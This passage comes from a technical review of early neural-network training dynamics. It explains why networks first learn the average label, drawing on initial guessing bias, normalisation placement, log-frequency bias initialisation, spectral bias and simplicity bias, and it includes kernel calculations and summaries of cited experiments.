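With eight inputs, this factor is 4.7 for one ReLU layer and 55 for ten layers. The advantage is smaller if the hidden weights also train, as in the earlier result of 2.5 for a whole two-layer network.

This seems to conflict with an experiment by Francazi and colleagues. They varied γ in an MLP-Mixer, an image classifier built from fully connected layers, by changing the preprocessing of its cat and dog pictures. With a higher γ, the network kept assigning most pictures to one class for longer, and its accuracy improved later.

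However, the share of pictures that a network puts in each class is a poor measure of its distance to the OCS. A network that gives every picture probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499 is practically at the OCS for two balanced classes, but it still puts every picture in the first class. Its class shares can become balanced only when its outputs vary enough between pictures to outweigh this small offset. Until then, the imbalance limits accuracy. With ten equally common classes, a network that puts 95% of pictures in one class can classify at most 15% correctly.

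### Where normalisation layers go

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which change the common component directly. Batch normalisation subtracts each unit's average over a batch of inputs and divides by its standard deviation. Layer normalisation does the same across the units of a layer, separately for each input. Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues (2026), in *Where You Place the Norm Matters*, first posted in 2025, prove that the effect in wide ReLU networks depends on both the type and the position:

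| Type | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | Moderate bias that does not grow with depth | Almost no bias |
| Layer normalisation | Bias that grows with depth | Almost no bias |

Batch and layer normalisation both subtract the positive average that ReLU creates when they are placed after it. When batch normalisation is placed before ReLU, it centres each unit, so every layer starts again from uncorrelated inputs. ReLU then creates a new positive average, and γ should stay near its one-layer value of 0.47. Layer normalisation has little to subtract when placed before ReLU, because the average across units is already about zero. It rescales each input's activations without making different inputs less similar, so γ increases with depth as it would without normalisation.

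The paper extends its result for layer normalisation to RMSNorm, a common variant that rescales activations without subtracting their mean. At the start of training, the two are equivalent before ReLU but not after it, because the mean across units is then positive and RMSNorm does not subtract it.

On CIFAR-10 images, untrained networks behaved much as the theory for random inputs predicts. Results on MNIST differed more from the theory, because many pixels have similar values in every image, but normalising before ReLU still gave more bias than normalising after it.

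The 2026 paper also compared training speeds for ResNet-9, a nine-layer convolutional network that normally has batch normalisation before ReLU. Moving the normalisation after ReLU lowered γ, and the network then learned CIFAR-10 faster and stopped favouring one class sooner. The paper plots the speeds but doesn't state how much time was saved. The move also changes the signals and gradients throughout training, so the more neutral start may not be why the network learned faster.

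A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing copies of the same small network with different random initial weights. Networks whose initial predictions were balanced improved on both classes at similar rates. Networks that initially predicted one class more often still had a large accuracy gap well into training, even though the classes were equally common. Overall accuracy during this stage mostly reflected accuracy on the initially favoured class, which could mislead anyone who chooses training settings from short runs.

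### Initial bias and trainability

In 2024, Francazi and colleagues had suggested that neutral starts train fastest. Bassi and colleagues dispute this. They build on an older theory of how signals travel through wide random networks. If the initial weights are too small, gradients vanish on their way through the layers, and if they are too large, gradients explode. Very deep networks train well only at the boundary, known as the edge of chaos. Bassi and colleagues worked out the initial guessing bias in each case:

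| Initial weights | Gradients | Bias in very deep networks |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | Vanish | γ unlimited; training barely removes it |
| At the edge of chaos | Stable | γ unlimited; training soon removes it |
| Too large, with ReLU | Explode | γ unlimited |
| Too large, with tanh | Explode | γ limited, sometimes below 1 |

By this account, the most trainable deep networks initially assign almost every input to one class. In experiments with tanh networks on a two-class version of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, networks initialised at the edge of chaos had the strongest bias. They also lost this bias quickly and learned fastest, while networks that started neutral never reached high accuracy. As in the normalisation study, the paper reports these speeds only as curves.

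The result for tanh depends on random initial bias terms. If the bias terms start at zero and the inputs are uncorrelated, a tanh network has c = 0 at every depth and so no initial guessing bias. Random bias terms give all inputs a common signal, which the layers can amplify.

Changing the weight scale changes both the initial bias and the stability of the gradients, and these experiments support stable gradients more than bias as the reason for fast training. Bassi and colleagues also fine-tuned a large pretrained vision transformer on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset. The original weights worked best and gave only a weak initial bias. Shrinking the weights made the bias strong and enlarging them reduced it, but both changes slowed learning.

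How long the initial weights matter can depend on the optimiser. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 from different initial weight scales. Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 85.0% for the smallest weights to 58.6% for the largest, although every network fitted more than 99.5% of the training data. Training for 5,000 epochs barely reduced the gap. With Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, the gap was 4.3 percentage points, and with a well-tuned SGD recipe it disappeared. The study shows that training can fit the labels without erasing the effect of the initial weights, but it did not measure which class the networks favoured.

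### From one favoured class to equal probabilities

Pellegrino and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and tracked its strong initial preference for one class. Before training, the network gave that class an average probability near 1 and the other nine classes almost nothing. During the first epoch, the averages moved to about 0.1, but accuracy changed little until later. This delay makes sense because when the probabilities are nearly equal, a small remaining offset still decides the predicted class.

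The researchers compared cross-entropy with two losses designed to reduce the influence of wrong labels. In the table, p is the probability that the network gives to an example's label:

| Loss | Formula | After the first epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −ln p | Probabilities of the correct class and accuracy rise for all ten classes |
| Blurry loss | −p^0.7 ln p | The same, but more slowly |
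| Piecewise-zero loss | −ln p if p > 0.1, otherwise 0 | The favoured class rises again and the others fall; accuracy stays perfect for the favoured class and poor for the rest |

Pellegrino and colleagues explain the last result by the lack of gradient from examples with low p. It can also be understood through the OCS. Under piecewise-zero loss, a network that always assigns probability 1 to the same class has zero loss on every example, whether its answer is right or wrong, so this arbitrary constant output is already optimal. It is also optimal under blurry loss, which is zero at both p = 0 and p = 1. Of the three losses, only cross-entropy has the label frequencies as its unique OCS.

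This makes the early move to 0.1 puzzling, because it occurred under all three losses. When one class has probability near 1, piecewise-zero loss has almost no gradient, and blurry loss pushes p further down whenever p is below 0.24. Something other than the loss may have evened out the probabilities.

Batch normalisation is one possible explanation. In evaluation mode, ResNet-50 normalises with running averages collected during training. These start at mean 0 and variance 1, which can let signals grow from layer to layer and produce extreme scores. The first few dozen batches bring the running averages close to the real values, whatever the loss. The paper does not specify which statistics it used for its validation images. If it used the running averages, the initial probability near 1 and its rapid disappearance could largely be artefacts of evaluation. Measuring the same images with batch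 statistics would show whether they are.

### Starting the output bias term at the label frequencies

A direct way to remove the early drop in loss is to start the network at the OCS. Suppose the weights initially contribute almost nothing to the scores, so that the score for class k is just its output bias term bₖ. The network then gives class k the probability

pₖ = e^(bₖ) / Σⱼ e^(bⱼ).

If qₖ is the share of labels in class k, setting bₖ = ln qₖ makes the numerator qₖ and the denominator 1, so pₖ = qₖ. The TensorFlow fraud tutorial uses the corresponding formula for two classes and a single score, b = ln(q/(1 − q)).

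With all bias terms at zero, the loss for V classes would start at ln V. If the output biases are instead set so that the network predicts each class k with its frequency qₖ, the loss starts at the entropy of the labels, −Σ qₖ ln qₖ. The difference is how much the loss would otherwise fall as the network learned the frequencies. It is zero for balanced classes but can be large for language. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens in which the k-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/k, the starting loss drops from 10.4 to 7.3 nats.

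The average gradient for bₖ is pₖ − qₖ, which is zero at the OCS, so if the network starts there, the average gradient doesn't move the bias terms at first. However, the formula places the network at the OCS only if the random weights add little to the scores. A network with strong initial guessing bias adds an arbitrary constant to ln qₖ, so it starts away from the OCS. Setting the output weights to zero as well would give the exact OCS.

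Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022), in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models*, tested this method on machine translation, where the label frequencies are the unigram distribution. The method had been used in language models since at least 2007 but had fallen out of favor. Meister and colleagues trained transformers to translate between English and German, Afrikaans or Rundi. They compared three setups, with bias terms set to log frequencies, bias terms set to zero, and no bias terms, using five random seeds for each.

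On five of the six datasets, the new start gave comparable or better final BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations. It also gave higher average BLEU over the first 20,000 of roughly 50,000 training steps on five of the six. We would expect the gain in early training because the new start skips the early OCS phase. The better final results are harder to explain. Meister and colleagues suggest that the new start may improve later training, or that storing frequencies in the bias terms may leave the other parameters free to learn context.

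They also trained with label smoothing, which moves a tenth of each label's probability to a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, so the log frequencies were not exactly optimal. The best constant prediction then gives token k a probability of 0.9qₖ + 0.1/V. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a token that occurs once in a million gets about four times its true frequency.

The bias terms hardly moved during training, even when they started at zero, so the models must have learned the frequencies with other parameters, unlike the linear networks whose output bias terms learn the average first. The size of the hidden activations may explain the difference. If hidden vectors have 512 entries of typical size 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.5, their common component has a squared length of about 256. Under gradient descent, the output weights would then change the constant part of the scores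 about 256 times as fast as the bias terms do.

More recent work on language models fits this explanation. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports that trained Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models encode the unigram distribution along a single internal direction. In Pythia, the only family tested at checkpoints from early training, this encoding was absent at initialisation and appeared within a few thousand steps.

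Starting the bias terms at the log token frequencies changed where the translation models stored information about token frequency. When Meister and colleagues removed the bias terms from these models after training, the remaining scores no longer favoured common tokens and tended to favour rare ones. Models whose bias terms started at zero still favoured common tokens after the same removal.

Meister and colleagues also tried to prevent the early OCS phase by penalising outputs close to the unigram distribution during the first steps. The resulting models were no better than those with ordinary training, and some were worse, whereas skipping the phase by starting at the OCS helped on most datasets.

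## The average as the lowest frequency: spectral bias

Neural networks tend to fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones, which is called spectral bias or the frequency principle. A constant function doesn't vary at all, so learning the average first looks like part of this pattern. However, spectral bias does not always come with an early OCS phase, and some changes that weaken the bias make that phase clearer.

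### The frequency of a function

Suppose each input is a point on a circle, given by its angle θ. Almost any function of θ that occurs in practice is a sum of waves,

y(θ) = a₀ + Σₖ (aₖ cos kθ + bₖ sin kθ),

where the frequency k is the number of cycles in one trip around the circle. Every wave with k ≥ 1 averages to zero over the whole circle, so a₀ is the average of the function. If the inputs are evenly spread, the zero-frequency part of the labels is therefore the mean label, which is the OCS under squared error.

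For inputs with many features, frequency describes how quickly the output changes as the input moves in a given direction. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) calls this the response frequency. It differs from the frequencies within an image, which describe how quickly brightness changes from pixel to pixel.

The match between the OCS and frequency zero depends on the inputs being spread evenly around the circle. If three quarters of the inputs lie on the half where cos θ is positive, the labels y = cos θ have a mean of 1/π, so the OCS is about 0.32 even though the function contains only frequency 1.

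### The first experiments

Two groups reported spectral bias independently in 2018. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, 2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network with 256 units per layer on a sum of ten sine waves. The waves had frequencies 5, 10, and so on up to 50, and their sum was sampled at 200 evenly spaced points. During 80,000 training steps, the network fitted the waves from lowest frequency to highest, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest.

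They tested this indirectly on MNIST by adding a wave-shaped error to the labels of two digit classes. A slowly varying error harmed accuracy on new images from the start. With a rapidly varying error, the network first came close to the true labels and fitted the error only later.

Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018), in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, trained a tanh network with four hidden layers on a rounded version of sin x + 2 sin 3x + 3 sin 5x. The network fitted the three main waves in order from lowest to highest frequency, even though the highest-frequency wave had the largest amplitude. For 10,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they measured frequencies only along the direction in which the images vary most. Fully connected and convolutional networks both learned the low frequencies first.

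None of the experiments with artificial waves tested whether networks learn the average first. The sine waves in both studies average to zero, so the OCS was zero, and a network with small initial weights already outputs roughly zero before training.

A later test by Xu and colleagues comes closer to the OCS. They replaced each label with a weighted average of the labels of similar images, where an image at distance r has weight e^(−r²/2δ). A small δ leaves the labels nearly unchanged. A larger δ removes more of the high frequencies, and in the limit every label becomes the mean label. During ordinary training, the distance between the network's outputs and the averaged labels first fell and then rose, and it reached its minimum earlier for larger δ. This happened in a tanh network on MNIST, and in a small convolutional network and VGG16 on CIFAR-10.

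In an early OCS phase, the distance to the OCS likewise falls and then rises. The test also compares each output with its own averaged label, rather than measuring only the mean output. However, the published curves use finite values of δ, so they don't show how close the outputs came to a single constant.

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, also found spectral bias in larger classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Changes that improved accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images tended to give functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class.

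### Why a kernel favours low frequencies

For evenly spaced points on a circle, suppose the NTK depends only on the angle between two inputs. Rotating all the points by one place then leaves the kernel matrix unchanged, and its eigenvectors are the waves themselves. With gradient flow on half the mean squared error and very many points, the learning speed of frequency k is

λₖ = (1/π) ∫₀^π K(θ) cos(kθ) dθ,

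where θ is now the angle between two inputs. If K changes smoothly with this angle, the fast waves in the integral nearly cancel and their speeds are low.

*Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (Cao, Fang et al., 2019) proves that when inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, wide networks learn slowly varying functions more easily than rapidly varying ones. *Spectral methods*, a 2026 paper on machine learning and quantum computing, notes that the kernel explains spectral bias only for some architectures and situations.

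Another line of theory starts from the smoothness of the network instead of a fixed kernel. Xu and colleagues prove that in a tanh network with one hidden layer and small weights, a lower frequency nearly always influences the gradient more than a higher one. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends the approach to deeper networks and other activation functions. The proof for one hidden layer requires both frequencies to be above zero, so it does not cover the average. The average needs separate treatment because, on symmetric inputs, a tanh network without bias terms can learn frequency 1 before frequency 3 but cannot learn a non-zero average.

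### A two-layer ReLU network on the circle

The circle is simple enough to compare the average with the other frequencies exactly. Take a very wide network

f(x) = √(2/m) Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ) + c,

where x has length 1 and m is the number of hidden units. The weights vⱼ and wⱼ start as independent standard normal numbers, the bias terms start at zero, and all parameters train at the same rate. For two inputs at an angle θ between 0 and π, the kernel is the sum of three parts:

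- The weights contribute [2(π − θ) cos θ + sin θ]/π.
- The input bias terms bⱼ contribute (π − θ)/π.
- The output bias term c contributes 1.

The first two parts contain π − θ because a random hidden unit is active for both inputs with probability (π − θ)/2π.

For frequency zero, (π − θ) cos θ and sin θ both have an integral of 2, so the weights give λ₀ = (2 × 2 + 2)/π² = 6/π², or 0.61. For frequency 1, (π − θ) cos² θ has an integral of π²/4 and sin θ cos θ has an integral of zero, so λ₁ = ½. The same method gives the other speeds:

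| | No bias terms | Input bias terms | Input and output bias terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 0 (average) | 0.61 | 1.11 | 2.11 |
| Frequency 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Frequency 3 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Speed of average relative to frequency 1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Progress of frequency 1 when the average is 95% learned | 91% | 85% | 63% |

All three networks learn the average first, but only slightly before frequency 1. Without bias terms, the network learns the two at almost the same time.

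Whether this produces an early OCS phase depends on the labels. Suppose the network has both kinds of bias term and all outputs start at zero. If the labels are 0.5 + 0.5 cos θ, the outputs already range from 0.16 to 0.79 when their average is 95% learned, so there is no phase in which the network gives every input about the same answer.

If the labels are 0.5 + 0.5 cos 10θ instead, the network learns the average about 990 times as fast as the wave. When it has learned 95% of the average, every output is within 0.002 of 0.475. Both cases have the same network, inputs and OCS, but only the second has an early OCS phase.

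Spectral bias therefore ranks all frequencies by learning speed, while an early OCS phase requires the network to learn the constant mode much faster than any other frequency in the labels. On the circle, learning speed falls roughly as 1/k², so there is no special gap after frequency zero. A gap can arise if the labels contain no low frequencies except the average, or if an output bias term speeds up learning of the constant mode.

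A network can learn the constant mode first without learning the other frequencies in any particular order. For example, a linear network with orthogonal inputs and a bias term can learn the constant mode first and all the other modes at the same speed.

### Bias terms and odd frequencies

The zero for frequency 3 in the table means a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms cannot learn that wave at all. In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019), Basri, Jacobs and colleagues prove this for all odd frequencies from 3 up.

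The reason is that ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. On the circle, z = w·x is a wave of frequency 1. Its absolute value |w·x| is the same at x and at the opposite point −x, so it contains only even frequencies. A sum of these ReLU units can therefore contain frequency 1 and any even frequency, including 0, but no odd frequency above 1.

In one experiment, the researchers solved for the output weights of a network with 2,000 hidden units and no bias terms to fit 51 points from cos 3θ. The network matched all the points using even frequencies but fit the function poorly between the points. When the researchers trained the hidden weights by gradient descent on 1,001 points, networks without bias terms made no real progress on the odd frequencies.

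Input bias terms remove this limit because the lines at which the hidden units switch on no longer have to pass through the origin. They add (π − θ)/π to the kernel, which raises the learning speed by ½ at frequency zero and by 2/(π²k²) at each odd frequency k, and leaves it unchanged at even frequencies above zero. The bias terms therefore speed up learning of the average and also make the missing waves learnable.

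With input bias terms, training time in the experiments grew roughly as k², as the kernel predicts. The measured exponents were 1.94 for a two-layer network, 1.94 for a network with five hidden layers and 2.11 for a ten-layer residual network. A network trained on a sum of waves with frequencies 4 and 14 fitted the frequency-4 wave after 50 epochs and the whole function after about 22,000.

In their theory, Basri and colleagues train only the hidden layer. Without bias terms, their kernel has an eigenvalue of 0.101 for the average and 0.125 for frequency 1, so the network learns the average second, after frequency 1. (The coefficients they print for frequencies above zero are twice the eigenvalues, because of how they define the Fourier series.) With input bias terms, the eigenvalues are 0.176 and 0.113, so the network learns the average first. Training the output weights as well speeds up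 learning of the average enough that it comes first even without bias terms.

More layers can also supply the missing frequencies. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, calculated the kernel of a ten-layer ReLU network without bias terms and found that it contained every frequency, with eigenvalues that fell as the frequency rose. Depth also made the eigenvalues of the low frequencies more equal, so deep networks should learn frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as 1 to 5, while shallow networks learn 6 to 10 much more slowly.

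### Why the gap grows with the number of input features

The constant mode's small lead on the circle seems to conflict with the kernel that Jacot and colleagues computed on MNIST, where the nearly constant mode was learned 42 times as fast as the next one. Part of the difference comes from the number of input features.

Spread the inputs evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and use the same two-layer network. After the constant, the slowest-varying functions are the linear functions of the input. The weights give each linear function a speed of exactly 1/d, because a random pair of inputs has a dot product close to zero when d is large. The constant doesn't need aligned inputs, and its speed approaches 1/π. The calculation gives these speeds for the average relative to the linear functions:

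| Input features d | No bias terms | Input bias terms | Input and output bias terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (circle) | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 14 |
| 100 | 32 | 62 | 138 |

With 100 features and no bias terms, a network has learned only 9% of the linear part of the labels by the time it has learned 95% of the average. In this case, spectral bias does include a gap between learning frequency zero and learning the next frequency, and the network goes through an early OCS phase if the mean label is non-zero and its outputs start near zero.

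The kernel decomposition of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová shows the same gap for a finite training set. When the numbers of examples and features are both large, they write the kernel matrix as the sum of a constant matrix, a multiple of the matrix of dot products between inputs, and a multiple of the identity. The constant matrix has one eigenvalue that grows in proportion to the number of examples. The eigenvalues of the other two matrices stay bounded if the numbers of examples and features grow at the same rate.

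This gap depends on the activation function. A tanh network without bias terms has a kernel that is zero for orthogonal inputs, so the constant matrix disappears no matter how many features the inputs have.

Real images differ from points on a sphere in two ways. They vary mostly in a few directions, so the network learns some linear functions faster, which reduces the lead of the average. But they also share a mean image, which increases that lead.

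### Unevenly spread inputs

When the inputs are unevenly distributed, a constant is usually no longer an exact mode of the kernel, so even a constant target can produce outputs that differ between inputs early in training. In the earlier case, three quarters of the inputs lie on one half of the circle. If every label is 1, the outputs of the two-layer ReLU network without bias terms initially rise at a rate of 0.93 in the middle of the crowded half and 0.29 in the middle of the sparse half.

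An output bias term adds 1 to both rates, while input bias terms add 0.625 in the crowded half and 0.375 in the sparse half. With both kinds of bias term, the rates are 2.55 and 1.66, so their ratio falls from 3.2 to 1.5.

Basri and colleagues (2020) show that the time a network needs to learn frequency k on a circle grows as k² divided by the local density of the inputs. They tested this on three regions with densities in the ratio 1:2:4. Learning was 1.96 times as fast in the middle region as in the sparsest, and 3.89 times as fast in the densest, close to the predicted factors of 2 and 4.

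A network can fit high frequencies in a region where training data is dense before it fits low frequencies in a region where data is sparse. In one example, the network needed 40 epochs to fit the slow wave in the sparse region, and by then it had fitted most of the fast wave in the dense region. *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) points out that most real training sets are highly clustered, while the kernel theory had covered only uniform or piecewise constant densities.

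### Fourier features and sine activations

Engineers often want a network to learn high frequencies quickly, for example to solve equations whose solutions have fine detail. A common method is to replace the input with Fourier features, which are sines and cosines of the input at many frequencies. A first layer with sine activations works similarly.

To see what this does to the average, take a wide layer of units √2 cos(s wⱼ·x + φⱼ) on the circle, with standard normal weights wⱼ and random phases φⱼ. Because the phases are random, sines would give the same result. If only the output weights train, the kernel is e^(−s²(1 − cos θ)), and the scale s controls how fast the features vary:

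| | s = 1 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of frequency 0 (average) | 0.47 | 0.040 |
| Speed of frequency 1 | 0.21 | 0.040 |
| Speed of frequency 3 | 0.008 | 0.038 |
| Speed of frequency 10 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.024 |
| Average relative to frequency 1, no output bias term | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Average relative to frequency 1, with output bias term | 7 | 26 |

Raising s from 1 to 10 nearly removes the spectral bias among low frequencies. Without an output bias term, it also removes the average's lead. With an output bias term, the lead grows from 7 to 26, because the features spread their learning speed over many frequencies while the bias term still acts on only one, the average. Reducing spectral bias can therefore make the early OCS phase clearer.

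Without phases, a layer of sine units is an odd function, like a tanh network without bias terms, so it needs an output bias term to learn the average on symmetric inputs.

Features can reverse the order in which a network learns frequencies. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) finds that a network with random Fourier features centred on a non-zero frequency μ learns frequencies near μ before low ones. It concludes that networks favour the main directions of variation in their data or features, which are not necessarily low frequencies.

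For example, if the features contain only frequencies 9, 10 and 11 in equal amounts, each wave has a speed of 1/6 and the average has a speed of zero. Adding an output bias raises the average's speed to 1. The network then learns the average first and frequencies 9 to 11 next, and never learns frequency 1.

### Other changes to the architecture

Recent designs change the order in which networks learn frequencies in more elaborate ways. Feng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention*, combine Fourier features at several scales with a mechanism that emphasises different scales for different inputs. Their network learned high frequencies faster than comparison networks built on the same features. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) adds gates to ReLU networks for the same purpose, and argues that fixed-kernel theory gives little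 guidance on how to modify finite-width networks.

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn their activation functions, are another attempt to control which frequencies a network learns first. *Autocorrelation Reintroduces Spectral Bias in KANs for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that spectral bias returns in these networks when successive data points are correlated. The paper measures this bias by the gap between the eigenvalues for low and high frequencies, so its result is another case of data changing the order in which an architecture learns frequencies.

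The choice of activation function also affects spectral bias in ordinary networks. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), ReLU weakens spectral bias because each unit can put a kink in the function. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues used training to find activation functions suited to particular tasks. For classifying images, they found a function much like a smooth ReLU. For predicting the class number as a numerical value, they found irregular functions that helped the networks represent sharper changes, and these networks were more accurate.

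How fast a network learns the average output depends on the activation function's mean output over random inputs, so two activation functions could have similar spectral bias but very different effects on the early optimal constant solution (OCS) phase.

### Initial weights and large waves

Large initial weights can obscure the order in which a network learns frequencies. Xu, Zhang and Xiao initialized one network's weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 and another's with 10. The first network's output began nearly flat, while the second's fluctuated strongly. Both fitted the training data, but the second did not do well on new points, and its frequency order was hard to see.

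The Fourier transform of a tanh unit partly explains this, because units with large weights contain far more of the high frequencies than units with small weights. For a unit with weight w on a single input, the amplitude at frequency 2 is 1/(2 cosh(π/(2w))) times the amplitude at frequency 1. This ratio is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for w = 0.1, 0.20 for w = 1 and 0.49 for w = 10.

Such a network can still learn the average first, but its outputs need not become constant. Suppose the initial output of the two-layer ReLU network with both kinds of bias term contains a wave of frequency 10. When the network has learned 95% of the average, 99.7% of that wave remains, so the mean output is close to the OCS while the individual outputs still differ almost as much as they did at the start.

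A large wave in the labels has a similar effect. With a fixed kernel, a wave's amplitude doesn't change what fraction of it the network has learned at a given time, which fits the result of Rahaman and colleagues. But a larger amplitude makes the outputs differ more. In the same ReLU network, frequency 2 is 20% learned when the average is 95% learned. If the wave's amplitude is ten times the mean label, the outputs already vary by twice the mean label in each direction. The network has learned a larger fraction of the average than of the wave, but its outputs vary too much for there to be an early OCS phase.

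In deep linear networks with small initial weights, a larger amplitude also speeds up the learning of a mode, so the network can learn a large enough wave before the average. Rahaman and colleagues tested amplitude ratios only up to ten, and only among frequencies above zero.

### The shape of the data and the optimiser

Rahaman and colleagues also showed that the same wave can be easy or hard to learn depending on where the inputs lie. They placed the inputs on a flower-shaped curve in the plane and defined the labels by position along the curve. The network learned high frequencies more easily when the flower had more petals, because a function that changes quickly along a folded curve can change more slowly across the plane. Folding the curve changes the frequency of every wave across the plane, but a constant label remains constant on any curve.

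The order also depends on the method used to fit the function. Xu and colleagues solved Poisson's equation, a standard equation from physics, with a neural network and with the Jacobi method, an older technique that improves an approximate solution step by step. The network found the low frequencies first, while the Jacobi method found the high ones first.

The optimiser can make a similar difference for a single network. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) attributes spectral bias to the architecture, the initial weights and the gradient dynamics together. Preconditioning means multiplying the gradient by a matrix before each step. If the kernel is fixed and invertible, an ideal preconditioner cancels it, and the outputs follow

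df/dt = y − f.

Every frequency, including zero, is then learned at a speed of 1. Outputs that start at zero move straight towards their own labels, and the early OCS phase disappears even though the architecture, data and initial weights are unchanged.

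## Simplicity bias: functions learned in order of complexity

A constant is the simplest possible function by nearly every measure. It has frequency zero, polynomial degree zero and a very short description, and a network with an output bias can compute it without hidden units. The early OCS phase therefore looks like a special case of simplicity bias, the broader tendency to learn simple functions before, or instead of, complex ones. Researchers use this term both for the claim that networks with random weights mostly compute simple functions and for the separate claim that training passes through simple functions on its way to complex ones. The first claim can explain why a network starts with nearly constant outputs, but only the second could explain why those outputs move to the average label.

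### Simple functions in random networks

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, tested the claim about random weights on a network with seven inputs and one output, each either 0 or 1, and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. The 128 possible inputs can be labelled in 2¹²⁸ ways, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers drew up to 10 billion sets of random weights and counted how often each labelling occurred. The r-th most common labelling had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. The most common one therefore had a probability of about 1%, compared with 3 × 10⁻³⁹ if all labellings were equally likely.

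All the common labellings were simple, in the sense that a standard compression method could shorten them a great deal. This fits a general bound from information theory, which limits the probability of a function to

2^(−aK + b),

where K is the approximate length of its shortest description, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. The researchers found a similar relation when they sampled the weights of a four-layer convolutional network and recorded how it labelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

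This bias can't favour the OCS. If the random weights are symmetric around zero, reversing the signs of the output layer's weights turns every 0 into a 1 and every 1 into a 0, and the reversed weights are just as likely as the original ones. "Always 0" and "always 1" are therefore equally common among random networks, even if 80% of the training labels are 1. This matches initial guessing bias, in which the random seed determines the favoured class.

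Valle Pérez and colleagues use the bias to explain why trained networks do well on new data. They assume training picks almost at random among the weights that fit all the training labels. A constant output fits the labels only if they are all the same, so this argument doesn't apply to the start of training.

Not all architectures have this bias. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) evaluated untrained networks on a grid of inputs and measured the frequency, polynomial order and compressibility of the resulting functions. ReLU networks computed simple functions at any depth and weight scale. With tanh or sine activations, deeper networks and larger weights gave much more complex functions. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, made the functions simpler, multiplying hidden activations together made them more complex, and width had no effect.

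Their frequency measure leaves out the constant part of the function. It is

Σₖ k|aₖ| / Σₖ |aₖ|,

where |aₖ| is the size of the wave with frequency k and both sums start at k = 1. The functions cos θ and 10 + 0.1 cos θ therefore both score 1, although the second hardly varies. An output bias term can't change the score at all. The measure shows how quickly a random network's output varies, but not whether that variation is small compared with the average, which is what matters for an early OCS phase.

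A bias towards simple functions is not always useful. In later work on activation functions, Teney and colleagues compared ReLU networks with decision trees on 16 tabular datasets. The ReLU networks generally did worse, and activation functions that favoured more complex solutions closed the gap.

### Simple functions during training

Kalimeris, Kaplun and colleagues conjectured in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) that there is a series of increasingly complex functions, each of which accounts for nearly all of the network's performance up to a certain time. They also conjectured that after that time, the network keeps what it shares with the simpler function and adds to it.

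They tested this on a two-class task made from CIFAR-10, using shallower convolutional networks as the simpler functions. Each shallower network continued to explain the same amount of the large network's performance even when the large network began to overfit, so training did not undo the simpler solutions. They acknowledge that the right measure of complexity is unclear and may depend on the data, the architecture and the initial weights.

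The test could not have detected an early OCS phase, because it measures performance by mutual information, which is how much a network's predictions reveal about the labels. Any constant prediction has zero mutual information with the labels. With 80% of labels equal to 1, a network can lower its loss by moving every output from 50% to 80%, but its mutual information stays at zero. The first function in the series could be a constant, but this measure can't distinguish the OCS from any other constant.

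### Small networks inside large ones

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, propose a mechanism for learning in stages. They measure complexity by the smallest number of units that a given architecture needs to compute the function. What counts as a unit depends on the layer:

| Layer | Unit | A simpler solution has |
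|---|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected | Hidden neuron | Lower rank (fewer modes) |
| ReLU, fully connected | Hidden neuron | Fewer kinks |
| Convolutional | Filter | Fewer filters |
| Self-attention | Attention head | Fewer heads |

An attention head is a part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a sequence.

Their argument starts with points where the gradient is zero. If a network with one hidden unit has reached the best solution it can compute, adding a second unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero doesn't change the output. In a ReLU or linear network, the new unit's gradient is also zero, because the gradient of its outgoing weight has its activation as a factor, the gradient of its incoming weights has its outgoing weight as a factor, and both factors are zero. The small network's best solution is therefore also a point of zero gradient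 in the larger network. It is usually a saddle point, because moving the extra unit's weights away from zero could still lower the loss.

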